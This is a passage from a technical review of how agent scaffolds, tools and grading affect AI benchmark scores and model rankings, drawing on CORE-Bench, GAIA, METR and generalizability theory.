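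| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a scaffold moved the score by only 2.5 to 5. But the researchers picked three models that were close together on a coding leaderboard, and their minimal scaffold deliberately lacked retries and any way of shortening long conversations, so these results don't show that scaffolds generally matter more than models.

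They also compared each pair of models across each pair of scaffolds, and the models swapped places in six of the nine comparisons. Six is the most possible with three models and three scaffolds, but it is weak evidence of an interaction between model and scaffold. If the models were equally good and luck alone decided their order in each scaffold, six swaps would still occur 47% of the time.

One easily overlooked design error is treating two versions of a scaffold as the same scaffold. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1's accuracy was about 40% higher in version 0.122 of Codex CLI than in version 0.130.0. In the later version, the model ran about two thirds as many commands and wrote a quarter as much text. A scaffold can also contain some of the answers. One of τ-bench's official scaffolds shows the model worked examples, and *The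 Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang and colleagues) notes that the airline examples reportedly overlap with the test. Unequal tools and time limits are more common problems, and they affect two of the best-known comparisons.

### CORE-Bench Hard and Claude Opus 4.5

CORE-Bench Hard has 45 tasks. In each one, the agent receives the code and data behind a published scientific paper, installs whatever the code needs, runs it, and answers questions about the results. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton project that compares agents, built a standard scaffold for the benchmark, CORE-Agent, to test every model the same way.

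Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench with the CORE-Agent scaffold. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, then ran it in Claude Code, Anthropic's native scaffold, and it scored 78%. The HAL team's December 2025 post, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, describes how the team checked his results and corrected the grading, which raised the score to 95%. The original grading had marked valid answers wrong on eight tasks, for example because of tiny rounding differences. The team removed a ninth task because it needed a dataset that was no longer online.

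The percentages correspond to 19 tasks out of 45, then 35 out of 45, then 42 out of 44. The score rose 36 points when the scaffold changed and another 18 when the grading was corrected, but these figures don't separate the two effects, because the team reported corrected grades only for the Claude Code run and not for CORE-Agent. If CORE-Agent had also produced valid answers to the eight misgraded tasks, its corrected score would have been about 61%, and the gap between the scaffolds 34 points. If it had produced none, the gap would have been 52 points. The effect of correcting the grader also depends on the scaffold, because a grader can wrongly reject a valid answer only if the agent produces one. When the team built the benchmark, the best agents scored about 20%, and few of these faults were visible.

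The Claude Code run also cost less, so the improvement did not come from spending more on the model. HAL's leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists that run at $87, compared with $153 and $169 for the two Opus 4.5 runs that scored 42%.

Other models gained less from the same switch, and one did worse:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% | +13 points |
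| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% | −9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% | +18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | +36 points |

These scores come from single runs marked by the original grader. With 45 tasks, chance alone gives each score a standard error of about 7 points, and the difference between two scores a standard error of about 10. Chance could explain the differences between scaffolds for Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1, but not the 36-point difference for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 scored lower than the older Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent but far higher in Claude Code.

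The HAL team offered two possible explanations. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weak models but hindered stronger ones.

### The same comparison on repaired tasks

Nadgir and colleagues, who include members of the HAL team, later rebuilt the benchmark. They removed 16 tasks, edited 15 and added 10, leaving 39, and made the grader less strict. They then ran three models in three scaffolds each, including OpenCode, an open-source coding agent:

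| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Developer's native scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82% | 82% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51% | 85% | 95% |

The gap for Opus 4.5 between CORE-Agent and Claude Code shrank from 36 points to 8, or three tasks. Opus 4.6 did better in CORE-Agent than in Claude Code, which is evidence against the idea that CORE-Agent's instructions hold back strong models. But GPT-5.4 lost 44 points in CORE-Agent.

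The scaffolds ran under different conditions. CORE-Agent had five hours for each task, while the others had 45 minutes. Five of the two Opus models' seven combined failures in Claude Code were timeouts, so Claude Code might have scored higher with more time. Reasoning settings also differed. Opus 4.5 used extended reasoning in Claude Code but not in CORE-Agent, and GPT-5.4 had a higher setting in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds. Because the tasks, grader and limits all differed from the original test, nobody can say which change closed most of the gap for Opus 4.5.

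The transcripts help explain what went wrong for GPT-5.4. In one task, its working folder in CORE-Agent contained broken links where the data should have been. GPT-5.4 left them broken, searched the web for the paper's published results and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. In Codex CLI, the same model reached the data, hit a crash, traced it to an overlong file path and fixed it. Opus 4.6 also found misdirected links in CORE-Agent, but it repaired them and passed. In Claude Code, it failed the task because time ran out after it had calculated the right answer but before the scaffold collected it.

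CORE-Agent also seems to have encouraged the poor practice of reading answers from images of figures. GPT-5.4 did this in 56% of its CORE-Agent runs, compared with 1% in Codex CLI. Agents that read a figure after the paper's code had run properly were right 93% of the time, but those that fell back on figures after abandoning the code were right only about half the time.

Nadgir and colleagues also argue that scaffolds change which tasks a model can solve, even when the total scores match. Opus 4.5 scored 82% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Each run failed seven tasks, and one task failed in both. Random failures would have overlapped on about 1.3 tasks on average, so two runs in the same scaffold could have disagreed just as much. The causes of failure are stronger evidence for the claim. Across the models, all six failures to install required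 software occurred in OpenCode, while 14 of the 18 wrong calculations occurred in CORE-Agent.

### Three scaffolds on GAIA

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, designed an experiment to measure the scaffold's effect and published his predictions before collecting the data. GAIA is a set of questions that require a general assistant to browse the web, read files and combine information. He used 53 questions from its easiest level and 86 from the next, with three attempts at each question.

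The simplest scaffold, ReAct, has the model alternate between thinking and acting. In the planner-actor-rater scaffold, one copy of the model writes a plan, another carries it out, and a third decides whether the answer is good enough. In the planner-executor scaffold, the model writes a complete plan without using any tools, then follows it.

On the harder level, the five models scored as follows, after Starace excluded attempts that a software defect had interrupted:

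| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-executor | Largest gap | Gap between the two planning scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26.2 points | 26.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22.1 points | 3.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 27.9 points | 1.3 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 16.7 points | 10.9 points |
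| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 5.8 points | 4.3 points |

Starace had predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. On the easier level, this held within Anthropic's family, with gaps of 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder level, Opus had the largest gap of all. He concluded that the prediction had failed and that better models will not necessarily make the problem go away.

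That conclusion depends heavily on the ReAct scores, but the planning scaffolds had a web search tool and a text editor, while ReAct had no editor and a browser that the model had to operate page by page. Starace acknowledges that any comparison with ReAct therefore measures the tools as well as the scaffold's structure, and calls the comparison between the two planning scaffolds the clean one. Between those two, the gap in scores shrinks from Haiku to Opus within Anthropic's family, as he had originally predicted, and almost disappears for Opus. This is a narrow test, though, because the planning scaffolds resemble each other. It shows mainly that Haiku did badly when it had to commit to a plan before trying anything.

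The software defect affected only Anthropic's models, and only in the planning scaffolds. Partway through the experiment, Anthropic's service began to return an error code that the company's software library could not read, and 314 attempts ended without an answer. The gap for Opus is 28 points if those attempts are excluded and 14 if they are counted as failures. Excluding them could also bias the result, because the attempts that triggered the error may have involved harder questions. With the planner-actor-rater scaffold, Opus answered correctly in 180 of 258 attempts and lost 43 to the defect. It would have scored 70% if all 43 had failed and 86% if all had passed, so the scaffold's lead over ReAct was between 14 and 31 points.

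Starace also ran every model with reasoning off to save money, although he had planned to leave it on. This kept the comparison equal, but it could have exaggerated the benefit of the planning scaffolds, because a model that reasons before it acts may do some of that planning anyway. The 28 points are good evidence that the scaffold and tools together can change a score greatly, but weak evidence about the effect of the scaffold's structure alone.

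### Comparisons that found little difference

METR's time-horizon estimates rely on its scaffolds, so it has good reason to check whether they limit models' performance. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time.

In February 2026, METR compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex. It had already tested Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, a scaffold in which copies of the model propose and rate several possible actions before each step. It then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex on the same tasks. METR repeatedly drew random samples from the results and recalculated the time horizon for each scaffold. Claude Code had a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the samples,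 and Codex had a longer one than Triframe in 14.5%. Codex may have performed worse than Triframe, but the difference was not statistically significant.

METR looked for faults that might have disadvantaged the company scaffolds. It read transcripts of tasks on which they had done much worse, and regraded some correct answers that the grader had rejected because of extra spaces or line breaks. It also worried that 8 million tokens might be too few for Claude Code, but quadrupling the budget barely changed the time horizon. Some of the remaining failures may reflect behavior suited to working with a person. At the end of many Codex runs, GPT-5 offered further help even though there was no user.

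The comparison is careful, but it cannot rule out a sizeable effect. In January, METR (2026) had estimated Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The comparison used a newer set of tasks, and giving both scaffolds the same tasks removes some of the uncertainty. A measurement this imprecise could still easily miss a difference of a third or a half.

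In a 2026 ICML workshop paper, Vats and Golev ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 48% in Goose and 50% in both OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK. MiniMax M2.5 scored 38% in Goose and 46% in the other two. They made one attempt per task, and the confidence interval for MiniMax M2.5's 8-point difference runs from 0 to 18 points. Their breakdown of failures lists slightly fewer solved tasks than these scores imply, which would make the largest difference 10 points. They also gave all three scaffolds nearly the same instructions, so the scaffolds were more alike than the versions people normally use.

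Agents failed in different ways depending on the scaffold. Agents in Goose usually stopped when they got stuck, agents in OpenHands-SDK more often submitted wrong solutions, and agents in OpenCode tended to run out of time. OpenCode had no limit on the number of turns, while the others stopped at 40, but most OpenCode attempts ended before reaching 40 turns.

OpenCode used about 1.1 million tokens per solved task with Qwen, while Goose used 28,000, a 40-fold difference. Vats and Golev consider the ratio robust because it compares the totals that each scaffold reports. But Goose's total works out at only about 750 tokens per turn. A turn normally includes the instructions, the tool descriptions and the conversation so far, so Goose may be leaving repeated text out of its count, and the true gap could be much smaller. If part of the gap is real, a token budget that is ample in one scaffold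 could be too small in another. In a comparison with equal budgets, the scaffold that uses more tokens could then solve fewer tasks because it runs out.

### Why the results disagree

The gap between two scaffolds depends a good deal on the quality of the baseline. METR compared the company scaffolds with strong alternatives, and GPT-5 gained nothing from the switch. METR's preliminary measurements suggest that it had already picked the better of its own scaffolds for each model. Gaps are much larger when the baseline suits the task badly. HAL tested models on 50 software repairs with SWE-Agent, a scaffold built for such work, and with its own generalist scaffold. According to Zhang and colleagues' survey of published results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with SWE-Agent and 34% with the generalist scaffold, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. How well a scaffold works also depends on the model.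 CORE-Agent produced both the best and the worst score on the repaired version of CORE-Bench, with different models.

The type of task probably matters too. METR's tasks and those of Vats and Golev are mostly software work, which often needs only a command line, and every scaffold in their comparisons had one. GAIA depends on web access, which differed between Starace's scaffolds, and some CORE-Bench questions can lead agents to try reading figures. But HAL's gaps of 34 points came from software repair, so the type of task can't be the whole explanation.

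Training on particular tools can make a model dependent on one scaffold. *DCAS* (2026), a study of command-line agents, reports that every fine-tuned model it tested did worse in at least one scaffold outside its training. Scores also varied much more between scaffolds after fine-tuning than before. Such dependence could explain why GPT-5.4 did so well in Codex CLI and so badly in CORE-Agent. It doesn't explain Opus 4.6's perfect score in CORE-Agent, or why GPT-5 gained nothing from Codex in METR's test. METR thinks GPT-5-Codex, a version trained for coding, might do much better in Codex than ordinary GPT-5, but doubts that its time horizon would more than double.

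Noise can account for many of the smaller differences, including most of those that Vats and Golev found, but not for the 44 points that GPT-5.4 lost in CORE-Agent. Noise can also hide real effects. The studies that found little difference are compatible with effects of 10 points or more, so they conflict with the others less than they seem to. Most plausibly, switching between well-matched scaffolds usually changes a score modestly, while a scaffold that works badly with a particular model or task can halve it. An evaluator who has tried only one scaffold doesn't know which case applies.

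### One common scaffold or the strongest for each model

An evaluator with a limited budget may have to choose between running every model in the same scaffold and finding the best scaffold for each. Zhu and colleagues argue for a common scaffold, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a higher score came from the model or its scaffold. They compare this to testing two wing shapes in the same wind tunnel, or graphics processors in otherwise identical computers. They would not use Claude Code or Codex as the common scaffold, because other companies' models would then be running in software designed for a rival's models.

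Reporting each model's score in its strongest scaffold also has practical problems. Evaluators rarely put equal work into every model. Starace notes that METR, in its original time-horizon study, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models and less on the rest. Picking the highest of several noisy scores also inflates the result. If a model's true success rate is 50% in each of three scaffolds, and the evaluator runs 50 tasks in each, the best of the three scores will average about 56%. Choosing the scaffold on a separate development set avoids this inflation.

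A common scaffold may put some models at a disadvantage. Zhu and colleagues suggest smolagents, an open-source library, as the reference, and HAL used it to build CORE-Agent. On the repaired tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 31 points below Claude Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent, but 5 points above it when each model ran in its developer's scaffold. A developer who used CORE-Agent to argue that GPT-5.4 was less capable than an older model, and therefore safe to release, would have been badly wrong. Zhu and colleagues compare controlled evaluation to a written exam and say that a candidate who fails it is unlikely to succeed in practice, but GPT-5.4 failed almost half the tasks in CORE-Agent and passed nearly all of them in another scaffold.

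The HAL team had assumed that models and scaffolds were independent enough that one scaffold would work for every model. After the result with Opus 4.5, they began to consider looking for scaffolds that suit particular models.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) show in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* that the risk of a scaffold changing how models rank varies by benchmark. They estimated inter-scaffold reliability, or how consistently two scaffolds rank models on the same tasks, and found values from 0.15 to 0.85, where 1 means full agreement. Using one scaffold for all models may be adequate for ranking them on benchmarks near the top of that range, but near the bottom, a different scaffold could easily produce a different ranking.

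The strongest scaffold is a better choice than a common one for claims about what a capable attacker could do with a model. Picking the best score can inflate the result, but overstating capability is less dangerous here than understating it. A common scaffold is still useful for tracking progress and noticing when a new model does unexpectedly badly.

Evaluators can often afford to run both. Starace observes that even one alternative scaffold can reveal that a score is fragile, and *DCAS* recommends reporting at least one scaffold that the model was not trained in. In the invoicing task, an evaluator could run each model in a plain command-line scaffold and in its developer's own, with the same network access and enough tokens and time in both. If one scaffold succeeds where the other fails, the evaluator should read those transcripts first, since they may show a fault as simple as CORE-Agent's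 broken links. If both fail, there is stronger evidence that the model lacks the skill, though a fault in the website or the grader would affect both scaffolds equally.

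## Separating the variance due to model, scaffold and task

A grid of models and scaffolds shows how much scores change, but not whether a ranking from one scaffold would hold on another. Exam designers have the same problem with essays. A student's mark depends on the student, the topic and the examiner, and a school wants to know whether the students would have ranked in the same order with a different topic and examiner. In 1972, the psychologist Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out a method for answering this question, called generalizability theory. Hardy and colleagues apply it to agents, treating models as the students, tasks as the topics and scaffolds as the examiners.

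### Deciding what counts as signal

The evaluator first splits the variation in scores by source. Some models and scaffolds are better overall, and some tasks are harder. Other variation comes from interactions, such as when a model is unusually good at one task or in one scaffold. Everything left over, such as luck, goes into a residual. The size of each source is its variance, the average squared distance from the mean.

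The evaluator then decides which sources of variance are signal for the claim and treats the rest as error. If a company is choosing an agent to sell, a good match between a model and its scaffold is signal because it is part of the product. The same match is error in a claim about the model alone, because it disappears when somebody uses a different scaffold. Reliability is the signal variance divided by the sum of the signal and error variances, so it ranges from 0 (all error) to 1 (all signal).

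Suppose every model attempts the same *T* tasks in the same *S* scaffolds. The reliability of the model ranking is then:

reliability = *V*(model) / [*V*(model) + *V*(model × task)/*T* + *V*(model × scaffold)/*S* + *V*(residual)/(*T* × *S*)]

Adding tasks shrinks the second and fourth terms in the brackets but leaves the third untouched. Only more scaffolds can reduce that one.

Hardy and colleagues measure these variances in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 50% success rate is 0 on this scale, and 20% is −1.39. In their model of pass-or-fail results, the residual variance has a fixed value of about 3.29. Suppose, in an invented case, that the variance is 1.0 for models, 1.0 for model by task and 0.5 for model by scaffold. With 50 tasks and one scaffold, the sum in the brackets is 1.0 + 0.02 + 0.5 + 0.07, or about 1.59, and the reliability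 is 0.63. Other designs give:

| Tasks | Scaffolds | Attempts per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.63 |
| 150 | 1 | 150 | 0.65 |
| Unlimited | 1 | Unlimited | 0.67 |
| 17 | 3 | 51 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 3 | 150 | 0.83 |

Tripling the number of tasks helps very little. Spreading roughly the original 50 attempts across three scaffolds helps more than running unlimited tasks in one scaffold.

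A model-by-scaffold variance of 0.5 means that the typical effect is its square root, 0.71 in log-odds. A model that succeeds on 20% of tasks in an average scaffold would succeed on about 34% in a scaffold that suits it better by this amount, and on about 11% in one that suits it worse by the same amount.

### A scaffold that helps every model equally

The formula has no term for a scaffold's overall quality, because a better scaffold that adds 10 points to every model's score leaves the ranking unchanged. It does change absolute scores, though. A model that scores 45% with the old scaffold scores 55% with the new one, so the choice of scaffold determines whether the model crosses a developer's 50% capability threshold.

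For absolute scores, the sum in the brackets therefore needs three more terms: the variance in task difficulty divided by *T*, the variance between scaffolds divided by *S*, and the task-by-scaffold variance divided by *T* × *S*. If these variances are 4.0, 0.5 and 1.0 in the invented case, the reliability with 50 tasks and one scaffold falls from 0.63 to 0.46, and unlimited tasks would raise it only to 0.50. Hardy and colleagues estimated absolute reliability for nine real benchmarks, using ordinary pass rates instead of log-odds. It was lower than ranking reliability on all nine and close to zero on several, and they concluded that none could support reliable absolute scores. This weakens the case for using such a score to show that a model is below a threshold.

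Even for rankings, the overall effect of a scaffold cancels out only if all the models ran in the same scaffolds, which isn't true of many leaderboards.

Reliability also depends on which models the evaluator compares. In the invented case, if the variance between models were 0.25 instead of 1.0, the reliability with 50 tasks and one scaffold would drop to 0.30. With a variance of 4.0, it would rise to 0.87, even though the test and its errors would be the same. Low reliability can therefore mean that the models are nearly equal rather than that the test is poor. When a model is judged against a threshold, the size of the error matters more than its ratio to the spread between models.

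### Results from nine benchmarks

The data came from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard: 29,923 attempts by 54 models in 13 scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues counted the same model at two reasoning settings as two models. They estimated the reliability of ranking fixed combinations of model and scaffold, which they call systems, and of ranking the models themselves:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Scaffolds | Systems | Models | Models, unlimited tasks |
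|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 3 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 65 | 3 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 2 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 3 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 2 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | 307 | 2 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | 165 | 2 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 2 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
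| Online Mind2Web | 300 | 2 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

These benchmarks rank systems very reliably, with reliabilities from 0.935 to 0.994. Their reliability for ranking models is lower, from 0.148 to 0.841, and even with unlimited tasks, each model reliability would rise by less than 0.10. Online Mind2Web, which has agents carry out requests on live websites, has the lowest model reliability despite having 300 tasks, while CORE-Bench Hard has the highest with 45.

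The variance estimates behind the table reproduce its model figures only if each model runs in a single scaffold, so testing each model in several should raise the limits. By the same formula, three scaffolds would raise the limit from 0.325 to about 0.59 for GAIA and from 0.153 to about 0.35 for Online Mind2Web. Even with unlimited tasks, reaching 0.75 would take about 7 scaffolds on GAIA and 17 on Online Mind2Web.

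Inter-scaffold reliability, the agreement between two scaffolds' rankings, ranges from 0.151 on Online Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. These values are almost the same as the two benchmarks' model reliabilities because, with one scaffold, the two formulas have the same denominator and differ only in whether they count model-by-task variance as signal. That difference is small when there are many tasks. The low inter-scaffold values are therefore not additional evidence that scaffolds change rankings.

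The estimates are also very uncertain. The 95% interval runs from 0.004 to 0.577 for Online Mind2Web and from 0.631 to 0.947 for CORE-Bench Hard. These intervals don't overlap, so the two benchmarks probably do differ, but it is much less certain where most of the others fall between them. Each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds, and on three of the nine, most models ran in only one. On USACO, a set of programming-olympiad problems, there were 14 combinations of model and scaffold for 13 models, so only one model ran in both scaffolds. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, only two did. The estimates for these two benchmarks therefore depend heavily on the statistical model's assumptions.

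The scaffolds were not a random sample either. Most benchmarks had one general-purpose scaffold and one built for that benchmark, and results from such a pair may not apply to a pair of good general-purpose scaffolds.

A reliable ranking can still measure the wrong thing. CORE-Bench Hard has the most reliable ranking of the nine benchmarks, yet its original grader rejected valid answers on eight of its 45 tasks. Much of its reliability comes from CORE-Agent, which separated the models more clearly than the benchmark's other scaffolds. The broken links that made GPT-5.4 fail in CORE-Agent show how a scaffold can separate models for reasons other than skill. A fault that affects every model and scaffold equally, such as a grader that rejects every correct answer to a task, doesn't lower ranking reliability at all, because it only makes the task look hard.

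Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the projected reliability of a measure of general agentic ability from about 0.44 to 0.75. This is useful for a general leaderboard but does little to support a claim about hacking, because results on customer service and olympiad problems are weak evidence of whether a model can break into a network.

### A study in which the model mattered five times as much

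Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* that a good scaffold is no substitute for a capable model, which seems to conflict with these results. They ran eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks. Each model attempted every task three times in Terminus-2, the plain terminal scaffold, and three times in its developer's native scaffold. They then estimated the average effect of each model and each scaffold, using a statistical model that adjusted for the difficulty of each benchmark. On scores from 0 to 1, the model effects spanned 0.451 and the scaffold effects 0.087, a ratio of 5.2.

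That conclusion is sound for their setup, but the ratio depends partly on the design. They chose models "spanning capability tiers", from GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6, which guaranteed a wide range. They also tested eight models but only four scaffolds, and larger groups tend to have wider ranges. Even if model and scaffold effects were equally variable, eight models would span about 1.4 times as much as four scaffolds on average. Adjusting for this reduces the ratio from 5.2 to about 3.8.

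The scaffolds were also all mature and general-purpose. Hardy and colleagues' data included some poor matches between scaffold and task. When they combined all nine benchmarks, the typical model effect was 0.78 in log-odds and the typical scaffold effect was 0.79. The interval for scaffolds, from 0.06 to 1.74, is so wide that either scaffolds or models could matter more.

Shi and colleagues also examined why agents fail. People labelled 200 transcripts of leading models failing hard tasks, and a language model extended the labels to 6,028. Wrong facts, faulty algorithms and changes that failed hidden tests were the most common problems in every scaffold, which suggests that many failures reflected missing skill. This evidence is weaker than the sample size implies, because the language model agreed only moderately with the human labels. Some of the tasks may also have been impossible, since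 the researchers later audited the hardest ones and rejected about a third as broken.

### How large effects disappear in a small average

The comparison of ranges uses averages, and averages can hide large interactions. Suppose four invented models run in two scaffolds:

| | Scaffold X | Scaffold Y | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 70% | +30 points |
| Model B | 50% | 40% | −10 points |
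| Model C | 60% | 50% | −10 points |
| Model D | 70% | 64% | −6 points |
| Average | 55% | 56% | +1 point |

Averaged over both scaffolds, the models range from 45% to 67%, a span of 22 points. Averaged over the models, the scaffolds differ by only 1 point. But the choice of scaffold can matter much more for a single model. Model A scores 40% in scaffold X and 70% in the other, so a developer who tested it only in scaffold X would underestimate its capability by 30 points.

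On the repaired version of CORE-Bench, GPT-5.4 gained 44 points from its native scaffold while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 8. In Shi and colleagues' study, each native scaffold ran only its own developer's models, so the results don't show how Claude would have done in Codex or GPT in Claude Code. The study's averages over 54 benchmarks could also hide cases where a scaffold helped on some benchmarks and hurt on others.

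Average scores can also hide interactions with tasks, because a model can get the same score in two scaffolds by solving different tasks. Hardy and colleagues estimated an 84% probability that success on particular tasks varies more between scaffolds than between models. This variation barely affects an average over many tasks, but it matters if one of those tasks is the attack that worries the developer.

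### Adding a model score to a scaffold score

If interactions between models and scaffolds were usually small, an evaluator could estimate a model's ability and a scaffold's ability separately and add them. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agent Psychometrics*, using public results from coding benchmarks. They used a form of item response theory, which predicts success from an ability and a difficulty. In their version, the log-odds of success are the model's ability plus the scaffold's ability minus the task's difficulty, with no term for how well the model and scaffold match.

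On Terminal-Bench 2.0, these predictions were as accurate as those from a standard version that gave every combination of model and scaffold its own ability. Ge and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5. Both versions scored about 0.925. The method scored 0.923 on combinations that were not in the data used to fit it, but whose models and scaffolds appeared there in other combinations. On SWE-bench Verified, letting each model have its own sensitivity to scaffold quality did not improve the predictions.

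This is the best evidence for treating model and scaffold as separate, but the test was lenient. A baseline that predicted each task's average success rate, with no information about the agent, already scored 0.839 on the unseen combinations. Most of the accuracy therefore comes from knowing which tasks are hard, and a large interaction between model and scaffold in a few combinations would barely change the score.

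The data were also sparse. Terminal-Bench 2.0 had about three scaffolds per model, and 46 of the 72 scaffolds across the four benchmarks that Ge and colleagues used appeared only once. When a scaffold appears with only one model, its estimated ability includes any interaction between the two. Ge and colleagues warn that the additive pattern may not hold as developers train models alongside their own scaffolds.

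When model and scaffold effects are additive in log-odds, the same scaffold can raise different models' success rates by different numbers of percentage points. An increase of 1.0 in log-odds raises a 50% success rate to 73%, but a 5% success rate only to about 12%. A scaffold that gives a weak model a small gain may therefore give a stronger model a larger one.

### A complete grid

The gaps in leaderboard data make interactions hard to estimate. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) avoided these gaps by running five open-weight models in five scaffolds, including Claude Code and Codex, on 107 medical tasks. Each pairing of model and scaffold attempted every task three times, for 8,025 attempts in total. The tasks were to calculate clinical scores, find facts in long patient histories, process clinical data and do hospital administration in a browser.

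For each kind of task, they calculated how far each model's average lay from the overall average, and did the same for each scaffold. The interaction was whatever part of a combination's average these two effects didn't explain, and the differences between repeats gave the run-to-run variation. They squared each part, added it up and expressed it as a share of the total. The last row below is an additional calculation of how large the interaction would look if there were none and only chance separated the repeats:

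| Source | Calculation | Patient histories | Data processing | Browser | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 73% | 47% | 36% | 73% | 58% |
| Scaffold | 5% | 25% | 10% | 10% | 12% |
| Interaction | 10% | 14% | 14% | 9% | 12% |
| Run-to-run | 12% | 13% | 40% | 8% | 18% |
| *Interaction expected from chance* | *4%* | *4%* | *13%* | *3%* | *6%* |

Wang and colleagues report that the scaffold and its interaction with the model account for about a quarter of the variance. This somewhat overestimates the lasting effect, because chance still affects an average of only three attempts. Chance alone would produce about half of the average interaction share and nearly all of the interaction share for data processing. The interaction for patient histories is well above what chance would produce.

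With all five models included, changing the model moved scores more than changing the scaffold on all four kinds of task. When the researchers kept only their three main models, the scaffold mattered more for patient histories. The ratio of the variance across scaffolds for a fixed model to the variance across models for a fixed scaffold was between 0.18 and 0.64 with five models, and 1.45 for patient histories with three. They note that it had been 7.8 in the software-repair grid with GLM-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6. Whether the model or the scaffold matters more depends on how different the chosen models and scaffolds are, so a general answer is unlikely.

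No scaffold was best for every model. The best scaffold clearly beat the second best in only 2 of the 20 combinations of model and task type, and both involved GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, in Anthropic's Claude Code. On the browser tasks, GPT-OSS-120B succeeded 26% of the time in Claude Code and never in OpenAI's Codex, where it used about a fortieth of the tokens. A scaffold from the model's own developer is therefore not always the best choice, at least for open-weight models.

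In the transcripts, scaffolds differed by up to 54 percentage points in how often the agent gave any answer on the calculation and patient-history tasks. On questions that agents answered in every scaffold, average scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. Much of the apparent difference in medical skill therefore came from whether the agent finished and submitted its work.

Wang and colleagues also built a scaffold with parts they could switch off, and their results show how model and scaffold can interact. Without the planning tool, GPT-OSS-120B's success on the browser tasks fell from 18% to almost zero, and its attempts became much shorter. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's success stayed at about 44%. Removing the tool lowered success by an average of 9 points across the two models, which is far from the effect on either one.

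### The average scaffold and the attacker's scaffold

Generalizability theory defines a model's true score as its average over all the scaffolds the evaluator has in mind. This average is suitable for ranking models, but not for claims about what a capable attacker could do with one. The variances are still useful for estimating how far above the average the model might score with the attacker's best scaffold.

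In the invented example, the scaffold variance and the model-by-scaffold variance were both 0.5, so a model's log-odds of success have a standard deviation of about 1.0 across scaffolds. A model that succeeds on 20% of tasks in a typical scaffold would succeed on roughly 37% in the best of three randomly chosen scaffolds and 44% in the best of five. The average over the five would be an accurate and reliable measure of typical performance, but it would understate the success rate in the best scaffold, and therefore the risk, by more than half.

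These figures depend on the assumptions that scaffolds are random draws and that their effects follow a bell curve, and nobody has shown either for hacking agents. They also describe a typical model, but a developer needs to know about a particular one. Testing other models across scaffolds can show how many scaffolds are worth trying, but it can't replace running the new model in them.

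## Testing single tasks for differential item functioning

The task-by-scaffold variance measures how much a scaffold's effect differs from task to task, but it doesn't identify which tasks are responsible. Exam designers test for differential item functioning (DIF) to find questions that may be unfair to one group of students. A question, or item, has DIF if it is harder for one group of test-takers than for another group of equal overall ability. An evaluator of agents can treat the runs in two scaffolds as the two groups and test which tasks are unusually hard in one of them.

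### Comparing groups of equal ability

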